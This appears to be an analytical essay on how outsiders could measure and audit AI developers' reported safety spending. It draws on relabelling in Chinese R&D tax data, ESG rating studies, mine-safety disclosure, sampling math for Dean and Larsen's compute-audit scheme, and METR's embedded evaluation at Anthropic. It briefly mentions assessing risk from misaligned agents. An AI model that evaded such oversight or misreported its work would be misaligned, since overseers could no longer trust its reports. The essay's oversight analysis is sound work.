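The best evidence on relabelling comes from a Chinese tax policy. Companies whose R&D spending exceeded a certain percentage of their sales could qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 25%. Daniel Yi Xu, an economist who studied the policy, recalled in an interview (Impactful Research, 2021) that his co-authors had shown him manufacturers' data in which reported R&D clustered at 3%, 4% and 5% of sales. These were the thresholds for large, medium and small companies, respectively.

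Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to measure how much of this R&D was real. They assumed that, without a threshold, the number of companies would change smoothly from one level of R&D to the next. A surplus of companies just above the threshold and a shortage just below it therefore show how many raised their reported R&D to qualify.

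To separate real research from relabelling, Chen and colleagues looked at other administrative costs, since Chinese companies recorded R&D as part of their administrative expenses. These other costs dropped abruptly at the threshold, as they would if companies had moved ordinary office expenses into R&D. Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) attributed about 30% of the increase in R&D to relabelling. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't conflict.

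The Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018) quotes another co-author, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, as saying that companies were "gaming the system a little bit". But the policy also produced real research. The 2018 version found significant productivity gains, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the program was worthwhile if other companies benefited even modestly from the research. A minimum safety share could likewise increase both real safety work and relabelling.

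If 24.2% of a reported safety share of 5% were relabelled work, the true share would be 3.8%, but the Chinese estimate doesn't predict how much AI developers would relabel. They could relabel more, because safety work has no agreed definition, whereas tax authorities have a legal definition of R&D and can punish companies that break it. They could also relabel less, because no frontier developer currently gets a tax cut for reaching a certain safety share.

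Charities have the opposite incentive, to report a low number, because many donors prefer charities that spend little on overhead, meaning administration and fundraising. Mixed work lets charities lower this figure. For example, a letter that asks for money and gives advice on preventing heart disease is both fundraising and public education. A charity might spend $10m a year, including $2m on such letters and $1m on administration. Its overhead is 30% if the letters count as fundraising and 20% if half their cost counts as education. US accounting rules set conditions for splitting such costs, but no equivalent rules exist for an AI project that serves both safety and capabilities.

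### Capability gains that look like safety gains

A company can also exaggerate the results of its safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's safety, measure anything different from general ability. It compared dozens of models' scores on these benchmarks with their scores for general knowledge and reasoning. On many safety benchmarks, more capable models and those trained with more compute scored higher. A company could therefore train a larger model as usual and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety.

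A company could use the higher scores to justify counting part of its training cost as safety spending. If the invented lab assigned 5% of a $1bn training run to safety, its safety share would rise from 3% to 4.25%.

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. A more capable model may really give fewer false answers, and companies with more compute may also do more safety work. But an increase in the score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the company did anything specifically for safety. *Safetywashing* recommends defining safety research by goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability.

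Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on 2026 models, so the result may not hold for newer benchmarks. Dean and Larsen reason similarly when they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work.

### When the figure is too low

A strict rule of this kind can understate a company's safety work. If $40m of the invented lab's $120m of safety research also makes its models slightly more useful, Dean and Larsen's rule would lower the safety share from 3% to 2%. Anthropic's rule for evenly mixed work also understates safety work, but by less.

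Requiring companies to publish their safety work could also lower the share they report. The AI Futures Project notes that companies might not want to use their best production code in safety experiments if they had to reveal it. A company could keep such experiments secret and leave them out of its official safety compute. If half of the invented lab's safety work were too sensitive to publish, only 1.5% of its R&D compute would count towards the minimum.

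No public evidence shows that Anthropic or any other frontier developer has manipulated a safety share. The Chinese tax study shows that companies may misreport a number when doing so benefits them. This is a reason to check developers' figures, but it isn't evidence that any particular figure is wrong.

### Signs that outsiders could look for

Some forms of inflation leave traces in information that companies publish for other reasons. Each trace also has an innocent explanation.

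| Sign | Possible inflation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The share stays just above a legal minimum | The company relabels enough work to pass | It adjusts its real spending to the minimum |
| Another category shrinks by as much as safety grows | Projects changed their label | The company moved compute to new safety projects |
| Safety compute grows much faster than safety staff and papers | The company counts idle chips or pads its experiments | A few experiments need far more compute |
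| Spending on outside data or research grows quickly | Capabilities work moved to suppliers | The company needs data written by human experts |
| The company skips a period or changes its definition | The old method would have given a low figure | The new method is more accurate |

Clustering is harder to detect among AI developers than among Chinese manufacturers because there are only a handful of developers. But an outsider could look for it in one company's reports over time. If the invented lab's reported weekly share normally varied by about a percentage point, but stayed between 5.0% and 5.1% after a 5% minimum took effect, the lab would clearly be managing the number. An outsider would then need to find out whether it was moving compute or changing labels.

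If a company published short descriptions of its safety projects each year, with the compute each one used, an outsider could estimate how much of a rise in the reported safety share came from a broader definition of safety. They would do this by applying the first year's definition to the latest projects. Suppose the reported share rose from 3% to 6%, but only 4% of compute met the original definition. One percentage point of the increase would then reflect growth in safety work under that definition, and the other two would come from broadening it.

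## Lessons from environmental and social reporting

Companies have published figures on their environmental and social records for decades, so researchers have had time to test them. This environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting covers matters such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and the independence of company boards. Its history is a fair comparison for AI safety figures because much of it began as voluntary claims, people still disagree about what good performance is, outside agencies rate companies on incomplete information, and independent checks arrived years after the first reports. It also has its own form of window-dressing, greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look greener than it is.

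### Why rating agencies disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, and pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99. If ratings follow a bell curve, a company that is above average on one agency's ESG rating has about a 68% chance of being above average on another's, compared with about 95% for credit ratings.

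To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators behind them into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They could then divide the difference between any two agencies' ratings into three parts. Scope is the part due to categories that only one agency covers. Measurement is the difference that remains in the shared categories when both agencies' scores are given the same weights. The rest is due to the agencies weighting the categories differently.

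| Source of disagreement | Average share | ESG example | AI safety equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 38% | Only one agency considers lobbying | Only one analyst considers protection against model theft |
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One analyst judges safety research by papers, another by staff |
| Weights | 6% | One agency cares more about labour practices than lobbying | One analyst cares more about alignment research than misuse monitoring |

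The 2025 counts illustrate the measurement problem. They put OpenAI level with Google DeepMind on safety papers but well behind on safety researchers, so an analyst who counted papers and one who counted researchers could disagree about which company did more, even if they agreed on what to cover and how to weight it.

The exact split depends on the method. When Berg and colleagues used a different statistical technique, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. Publishers of safety indices would therefore gain little agreement by adopting the same weights. Rating agencies disagreed even on simple facts that anyone can look up. Two agencies scored whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, and their scores correlated at only 0.59.

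Some of the disagreement between rating agencies comes from a halo effect, in which an agency that likes a company scores it well on everything. After allowing for the company and the category, which agency was rating a company explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. The halo effect may arise because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics. A safety index could reduce it by having one reviewer grade every developer's testing and another grade every developer's security.

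### Does more disclosure help?

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. If the agencies disagreed because they lacked information, more disclosure should have brought them closer together. The study covered 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from three large agencies and Bloomberg's score for how much each company disclosed. Disagreement also grew when a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, compared with companies not subject to the new rules, so the pattern probably does not arise just because controversial companies choose to disclose more.

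Their explanation is that agencies fill gaps in disclosure in similar ways. If a company doesn't report on an important issue, they all tend to assume it performs badly, and on a minor issue they assume it is average. Once the company publishes an injury rate, each agency has to decide whether that rate is good. The effect came mainly from environmental and social matters. It was weaker for governance, where official codes already describe good practice.

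Analysts' estimates can become more accurate even as they diverge. Suppose three analysts know nothing about a lab and all assume that its safety share is 2%. The lab then publishes a list of projects, and the analysts revise their estimates to 3%, 5% and 8% because they treat mixed work differently. If the share under an agreed definition is 5%, their average error has fallen from 3 percentage points to 1.7.

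In a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) favors standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how raters interpret them could hinder innovation. For AI developers, that could mean publishing how much compute they use for each type of project, in standard categories, and leaving analysts to decide which categories count as safety.

### Projected and actual environmental spending

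Environmental budgets are the closest match to safety budgets. US securities rules have long required companies to disclose material spending they expect on pollution-control equipment. Patten (2005), in *The accuracy of financial report projections of future environmental capital expenditures*, compared these projections with later spending and found that companies usually spent less than they had projected. Managers predict their total capital spending fairly accurately, according to *Does managerial ability affect the quality of environmental financial disclosure?* (2019), so general difficulty with forecasting doesn't explain the shortfall well. But that study also found smaller errors in environmental projections at companies with more able managers, so some of the shortfall may reflect a lack of skill rather than greenwashing.

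Costs can also turn out lower than forecast. *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule* (Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2014) found that the US Environmental Protection Agency had overestimated the capital costs of a pollution rule by 30–100%. Companies spent only 50–77% of the forecast, partly because they used cleaner technology and had flexibility in how they complied. Similarly, an AI developer that spends $150m of a promised $200m on safety may have found a cheaper way to do the work, or may have cut it. An outsider couldn't tell which without knowing what the money was meant to achieve.

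Reported spending can also exceed what environmental protection costs a company. *Are We Overstating the Economic Costs of Environmental Protection?* compares plants' reported spending on pollution control with changes in their total costs. Each additional dollar of reported spending came with only 13 cents of additional cost. This could happen if, for example, a plant reports the full price of a cleaner furnace as environmental spending, although the furnace also saves fuel. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 61 cents, which gives a 95% range from a saving of $1.07 to a cost of $1.33, so each reported dollar could have added a full dollar to costs. Similarly, an AI lab might report a $100m safety project that replaces $60m of testing it would have done anyway. The $100m would be the correct figure for the project, but the lab's total spending would have risen by only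 $40m.

Publishing an amount also does not identify the better performers. *Corporate Disclosure of Environmental Capital Expenditures* reports that companies disclosing their environmental capital spending did not go on to improve more than those that didn't. The amounts were nearly always too small to be financially material, which suggests that many companies disclose nothing because they have little to report.

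### How a company produces such a figure

Few outsiders have seen how a company decides what counts as environmental spending. Laine, Järvinen and colleagues interviewed 26 employees of a Finnish energy company, one of the world's leading peat producers, for *Ambiguity of financial environmental information* (2017). The company had published environmental spending figures since 1988, when it said 7% of its investment in production fields went to environmental protection. It sometimes reported spending to the nearest thousand euros.

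The figures were much more precise than the process that produced them. Subcontractors did all the peat production, and the company's accountants had to judge how much of each fee was environmental. Staff forgot or ignored the official guidelines and the company's policy when they processed invoices. The chief of accounting said there was sometimes only "a thin line" between environmental and other investments. An AI developer would face the same problem with a contractor that both tests its models for dangerous abilities and writes training data for them.

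The company also presented spending as voluntary when much of it was needed to get or keep environmental permits. One business controller thought only spending beyond legal requirements should count. This distinction will matter more for AI developers as governments pass safety laws. If the invented lab spends $120m on safety compute and new rules require $90m of that, the total measures the resources used, but the remaining $30m better measures what the lab chooses to do.

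Laine and colleagues do not think greenwashing fully explains the figures. Many employees believed in environmental protection, and accountants worked hard on the figures, although several doubted that the figures affected any decision. The chief financial officer wanted to know the company's impact on the environment rather than how much it had spent. The study covers only one company, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it shows that a written definition is not enough if the people who code the invoices don't apply it.

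### Mine safety and the Dodd-Frank Act

Mandatory disclosure can make workplaces safer, at least where the underlying data are good. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. The section required companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. They also had to announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards.

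The government already published these safety records on a website, so the law only changed where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used this to isolate the effect of putting safety data in front of investors. It compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners didn't have to file financial reports with the SEC, before and after the law. If injuries had fallen by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, for example, the law's estimated effect would be 0.80 ÷ 0.92 − 1 ≈ −13%.

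The estimated effects were an 11% fall in violations per hour of inspection and a 13% fall in injuries. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Two findings support this assumption. The groups showed no significant differences in trend between 2000 and mid-2010, and they responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to all mines. The fall in injuries makes it less likely that violations fell merely because inspectors became more lenient.

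The improvement came with a fall in coal mines' output per hour worked, which the paper describes in two ways. The abstract reports a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity, while the introduction reports additional labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. These are not equivalent, since a 0.9% fall in productivity would cost only about 0.3% of revenue if wages were 30% of revenue.

Pressure from investors probably explains part of the effect. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after a company announced an imminent danger order. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds also cut their holdings, by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website.

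This is evidence that moving a figure from a blog post to a financial report could change what an AI developer does. But the mines' figures came from government inspectors, who visited surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, while an AI developer would report its own safety share. Mine investors also had reason to fear violations, which can lead to fines or closure, whereas some investors in an AI developer might welcome a lower safety budget because it leaves more money for products.

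Disclosure doesn't always change behavior, even when the figures are reliable. Serafeim's *ESG: Hyperboles and Reality* gives the example of executive pay, which companies disclose in detail with little effect on how much executives receive. Serafeim also points out that most ESG measures describe activities rather than outcomes. A safety budget describes an activity too, whereas the mine study could test its results against an outcome, injuries.

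### Whether outside checks improve the data

Corrections are one sign that a check works. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies that paid for an independent check of their sustainability reports were more likely to restate earlier figures. They interpret this as a sign that the checkers found mistakes. The checks may not have caused all the corrections, because companies that buy them may also be more careful or publish more numbers. Still, a company may never have corrected a safety figure because no one has looked for errors.

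Checking the numbers in a report doesn't ensure that the report is complete. Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, compared 23 energy and mining companies' sustainability reports with independent information about the companies. All the reports had an A or A+ rating under a leading reporting standard, where the plus sign meant that an outsider had checked the report. The reports omitted about 90% of the significant negative events that Boiral identified. A checker could similarly confirm that an AI developer spent $120m on safety without asking whether it had cancelled a test.

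### What the EU's retreat shows about cost

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would eventually have required about 50,000 companies to publish detailed ESG reports and have them checked. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting about 80% of them. That December, EU negotiators agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450m in annual turnover, and dropped a plan to introduce stricter checks later. The Commission had estimated that its wider package of changes would save businesses about €6.3bn a year in administrative costs.

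The total cost of a reporting rule depends on how many companies it covers. If a report costs €500,000, 50,000 companies would pay €25bn in total, while the nine developers in the AI Safety Index would pay €4.5m. The EU kept the reporting duty for the largest companies. Anthropic is far above both size limits, so the case for sparing smaller businesses wouldn't apply to it. A small AI developer could make that case, so a rule for frontier developers would need a threshold that takes account of it.

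The EU's decision is evidence that lawmakers thought reporting cost most companies too much, but not that the reports were useless. It also shows that lawmakers can narrow a legal duty to report before most companies have started reporting. Some companies with 500 to 1,000 employees had already published their first reports under the directive and may now stop, leaving outsiders without the later figures they would need to detect a trend.

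### Where the comparison breaks down

Carbon emissions have a physical unit, so a company can calculate them by multiplying the fuel it burns by the carbon dioxide each litre produces, and an auditor can check the fuel bills. Outsiders can sometimes measure pollution directly. University researchers drove Volkswagen diesel cars with measuring equipment on board and detected excess nitrogen oxide emissions, which software in the cars had reduced during official tests. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. In the same month, a well-known sustainability index named Volkswagen the leader of its industry.

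Compute also has a physical unit, the chip-hour, but no instrument can measure whether a chip-hour was used for safety work. A developer's total compute is therefore like a factory's emissions, while the share used for safety is more like the Finnish company's environmental spending. Evidence that companies can report emissions accurately gives little reason to expect developers to report safety shares accurately.

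The small number of developers makes inspection easier. MSCI, one of the agencies that Berg and colleagues studied, rated 9,662 companies. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi report that large ESG agencies each employed more than 150 analysts. With 150, MSCI would have had one for every 64 companies. A team of 15 could assign more than one analyst to each of the nine developers, which would leave time to read project descriptions and interview staff.

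But the same small number makes it harder to learn whether disclosure works. Researchers could compare injuries at many mines that had to disclose with injuries at many that didn't. With nine developers, one unusual company could determine the result. AI safety also has no obvious equivalent of the injury count, because the catastrophes that much safety work is meant to prevent haven't happened, and a developer could spend very little on preventing them for years without any visible harm.

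## What an audit of safety spending would require

Investors in American mines could trust the safety figures because government inspectors collected them. Nobody collects such figures on AI developers' safety spending, and a financial audit doesn't separate safety from other work. An audit of safety spending would need a written definition of safety work, a complete record of compute and staff time, rules for counting work that serves both safety and other purposes, an independent auditor with access to the records, a published method with an estimate of its error, and a penalty for misreporting.

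### From definition to penalty

A definition works if two people who read the same project description put it in the same category. A company can test this by having two reviewers sort 100 projects separately, but it should ignore the overall rate of agreement. If each reviewer labels five projects as safety and only two of those are the same, they agree on 94 of the 100 projects but on only two of the eight that either of them called safety.

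The record has to cover all compute, including failed and idle jobs, so that an auditor can compare it with the number of chips the company owns or rents. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented lab's $7bn of compute pays for about 400,000 chips, or 134 million chip-hours a fortnight. If its logs account for 98% of these, the missing 2.7 million chip-hours are more than the 2.3 million that went to safety. If the missing work was capabilities research, adding it to the lab's R&D compute lowers the safety share only from 3% to 2.9%, but the gap matters far more when the audit is checking a limit on capabilities work.

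An audit would also need a record of staff time. Universities already keep such records for US federal grants, whose rules require salary charges to match the work people did. An AI developer could ask its researchers to report how they divided each week between a few categories of work.

The company states its rule for mixed work, and the auditor checks that staff applied it to every project. The auditor doesn't have to decide which rule is best, and so could approve either 3% or 5.5% for the invented lab, depending on how the lab counts its $100m project on learning from human feedback.

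An auditor of safety spending would need the company's invoices and contracts as well as its logs, because the logs don't show capabilities projects that a supplier carries out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices, which would require much of the same access.

A published method lets readers see what changed between reports. METR (2026) set a useful precedent by releasing both the original and revised versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

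The penalty for misreporting should exceed what a company gains from it, and current law falls well short of that. California's frontier AI act bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1m per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The act doesn't require companies to publish or audit their safety spending. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for outside evaluation of models, but not of budgets. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). There is no sign that this pledge covers spending.

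### Three levels of checking

Accountants already have standards for checking information outside the financial statements. ISAE 3000 is the general international standard, and ISSA 5000 covers sustainability reports for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. An accountant could use ISSA 5000 to check a safety share published in a sustainability report, and ISAE 3000 to check one published on its own. Both standards require the accountant to confirm beforehand that the company has suitable criteria, meaning a definition and rules that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A company that says only that safety "runs through" every team would not meet this requirement.

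Both standards offer reasonable assurance, which is the level of a financial audit, and limited assurance, which requires less evidence. A cheaper alternative, agreed-upon procedures, falls under a separate standard, ISRS 4400. The accountant carries out checks that the client has agreed to and reports the results without drawing a conclusion.

| Type of engagement | What the accountant might do with a safety share | What the report would conclude |
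|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Test how staff label jobs, re-sort a large sample of projects, match chip-hours to invoices | "In our opinion", the figure is correct in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Question managers, compare the figure with earlier periods, re-sort a few projects | Nothing came to the accountant's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Draw 30 projects and check that each has a signed description | 28 of the 30 had one; no conclusion about the figure |

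Limited assurance is easy to misread, because an accountant who checks very little will find few errors, and the standards set no minimum probability of catching one. Agreed-upon procedures could suit a company's first year, when its records may not be good enough to support an opinion, provided the company doesn't advertise the result as an audit.

The audit would need a numerical limit for what counts as a "material" error. A common rule of thumb in financial audits is 0.5–1% of total expenses. The invented lab has expenses of $8bn, so 0.5% is $40m, a third of its $120m of safety compute. An auditor using that limit could accept any safety share from 2% to 4%. A limit of 10% of the safety figure itself would narrow this range to 2.7–3.3%.

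### Dean and Larsen's scheme

The most detailed plan for checking how a developer divides its compute is a four-step one that Dean and Larsen published on 17 November 2026.

An audit would require the company to log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type and time. The log would divide jobs into four types: R&D, external inference (running models for customers), internal inference (running them for the company's own staff and agents) and monitoring. An R&D entry would also name the job's owner, code and datasets, and link to any jobs or agents the job started and any agent that started it. An external inference entry would record whether the output feeds into training. The company would keep transcripts of inference except where it has agreed to retain no data.

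The links could be the most useful part for an auditor. A researcher can easily label a job "safety evaluation", but it is harder to hide that an agent then used the results to choose training data for the next model.

To classify its compute, the company converts all chip-hours to one unit, estimates how much was idle, and sorts the rest into capabilities and other work. AI and people each do part of the sorting. Mixed work counts as capabilities.

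**Disclosure.** The company publishes the breakdown at regular intervals, for example every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used. Until financial disclosures can include the report, Dean and Larsen would put it in the framework that California already requires. They expect the risk of making a false statement to "galvanize a lot of self-verification internally".

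**Verification.** A third-party auditor checks the disclosure.

The scheme would need two changes to become an audit of safety spending. First, it only separates capabilities from everything else, so the company would have to split the second category to exclude research that has no bearing on safety, such as a study of how customers use a chatbot. Second, the company would have to add staff time, which the logs leave out. Pay makes up $80m of the invented lab's $200m of safety spending, so the scheme would otherwise miss 40% of the total.

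### What thirty projects can show

An auditor who samples projects in proportion to their compute will probably include the largest ones. Suppose a lab labels 100 projects as safety work, and the largest, which uses 20% of their total compute, is really capabilities work. The auditor has a 30% chance of selecting that project by picking 30 of the 100 with equal probability, and a 99.9% chance by making 30 draws weighted by compute.

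If a share *r* of the compute labelled as safety is mislabelled, the chance that *n* such draws include at least one mislabelled project is:

**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

With 30 draws, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled project is 79% if 5% of the compute is mislabelled and 96% if 10% is. Finding none is therefore reassuring but far from conclusive. The mislabelled share could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate one sample in 20 would contain no mislabelled projects. Finding one raises this upper limit to about 15%.

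These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mislabelled project in the sample. That is optimistic, since the person who wrote a project's description may have wanted it to sound like safety work. If 5% of projects are mislabelled, the chance of catching at least one falls from 79% to 53% when the auditor spots only half of the errors.

| Projects drawn | Chance of drawing an error if 5% is mislabelled | Highest plausible rate after a clean sample | The same, if the auditor spots half of the errors |
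|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 60 | 95% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | >99.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Even the first row is useful for auditing a safety share. If a tenth of the invented lab's safety compute were really something else, its share would fall from 3% to 2.7%. Large-scale relabelling would be obvious. If the lab had reached 5% by adding $80m of mixed projects to its $120m, 40% of the labelled compute would be wrong under a strict rule, and the auditor would expect about 12 of the 30 draws to be mislabelled.

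The auditor has to draw the sample. A company with 5% of its safety compute mislabelled gets a clean sample, with nothing mislabelled in it, 21% of the time. If it drew its own samples, it could expect to find a clean one within about five attempts and publish that. The auditor also has to read material beyond a project's published description, such as its code and the messages in which staff proposed it.

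An auditor who samples only the projects that the company counted as safety can find only work that was wrongly included. To find safety work that the company counted as capabilities, the auditor would have to sample the capabilities projects too, and few companies would object to the resulting corrections, which would raise their safety figure.

### Testing the 6% claim

Dean and Larsen consider how a company could manipulate its own breakdown and conclude that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures would bring the error down to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This figure is a reasoned estimate for a plan that no developer appears to have tried, so it deserves less confidence than an error rate measured in practice.

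Whether a 6% error is acceptable in an audit depends on what it is a percentage of. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If the audit were off by six percentage points, the true figure would be at most 26%, so there would still be a slowdown. But the company spends only 4% of its compute on non-capabilities research, which is less than the six-point error. If the error is instead 6% of the reported capabilities figure, it comes to 1.2 points of compute, which is still almost a third of the safety category. The estimate of safety spending would be usable only if the error were 6% of the safety category itself, which would put the true figure between about 3.8% and 4.2% of compute.

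Under the sampling formula, an auditor needs 49 clean draws to show with 95% confidence that no more than 6% of safety compute is mislabelled, or 99 if the auditor spots only half of the errors. Thirty draws from one report aren't enough, but thirty from each of two to four consecutive reports would be if the company's behaviour stayed the same. Sampling the company's logs can't detect work on compute that was never logged, so a claim that covers every kind of cheating needs other checks, such as matching the logs to power use, chip purchases and payments to suppliers.

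### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No outsider seems to have audited a frontier developer's safety spending, but METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows what deep access can achieve. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. That is about half a year's work for one person.

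*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic. An auditor of safety spending would want much of this data, which included figures on training compute in many areas, headcount, and spending on AI agents over time, along with internal surveys and documents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. It considered the two Anthropic employees who worked with it most closely to be the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. The summary doesn't mention how compute was divided between safety and capabilities, which METR didn't need to know for its question.

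Access still had limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data that it considered too sensitive.

The redactions were a bigger problem. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

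Readers can still examine part of the argument. METR estimates a doubling in speed but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores behind the estimate give 1.9 times, and Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Readers have to take METR's word for the redacted parts. For example, METR found that no major bottleneck seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. METR wrote that its own view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed internally. A reader who could see the evidence might side with the minority. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public therefore has to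 trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Outside assessments can avoid heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from misaligned agents. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The amount of redaction probably depends on the question, since an explanation of why research is speeding up could help competitors speed up too. Evidence on safety spending would fall between the two in sensitivity. The safety share reveals little, and Anthropic has already published one, but competitors might infer a company's plans from a list of its projects and their compute.

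Access also lets a reviewer compare what a company tells the public with what it writes internally. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. An auditor could catch a similarly uninformative figure for the safety share, such as "over 5%" when internal documents put it at 5.02%, give or take two points.

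### What embedded evaluators could check

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. The first are a team from METR, and Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving them this access. Sam McCandlish described the arrangement as separate from the assessment of research speed. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

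Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the highest tier. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and safeguards, but its work is at an early stage. OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment but had not presented a plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

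None of these evaluators has announced a review of safety spending. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and Anthropic plans to have evaluators monitor its compute figures. For the 6% figure, an embedded evaluator could measure how much compute went to safety in the weeks before and after 13–20 July, and how much evenly mixed work Anthropic had counted as capabilities. The evaluator could then reclassify a random sample of projects and ask their leaders whether the labels were right. At OpenAI, a similar team could add up the compute used on the 2023 pledge and check how often managers refused requests for more.

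METR's limited access would hinder some checks. It can't see customers' data, so it would struggle to confirm that compute recorded as serving customers doesn't also produce training data. It also can't see model architecture, which an auditor may need to tell whether an experiment makes a model safer or merely more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

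### Objections

**Trade secrets.** Anthropic counts compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so an audit has to separate what the auditor sees from what the public sees. An auditor can read the full list of projects and publish only the safety share, the method, the error rate and the number of projects sampled. Dean and Larsen's 30 project descriptions would be harder to publish. If the company may remove some, the auditor should at least state how many were removed and how much of the sampled compute they represent. Otherwise the company could remove the projects that outsiders wouldn't count as safety work.

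**Cost.** Checking 30 projects in each report, with a report every two weeks, means 780 checks a year. If each check takes a day, the auditor needs three or four full-time people. At $500,000 each, they would cost the invented lab less than $2m, or about 1% of its safety spending. If its 1,000 researchers each spent five minutes a week recording their time, that would equal the working time of two more full-time employees. The logging system would probably cost more, but a developer already has to track its chips to schedule jobs. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. An auditor would have to decide whether Anthropic's share counts as safety spending.

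**Independence.** Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It still depends on developers for access and free use of their models, so a company could punish a harsh report by not inviting METR back. Accenture has a different conflict, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

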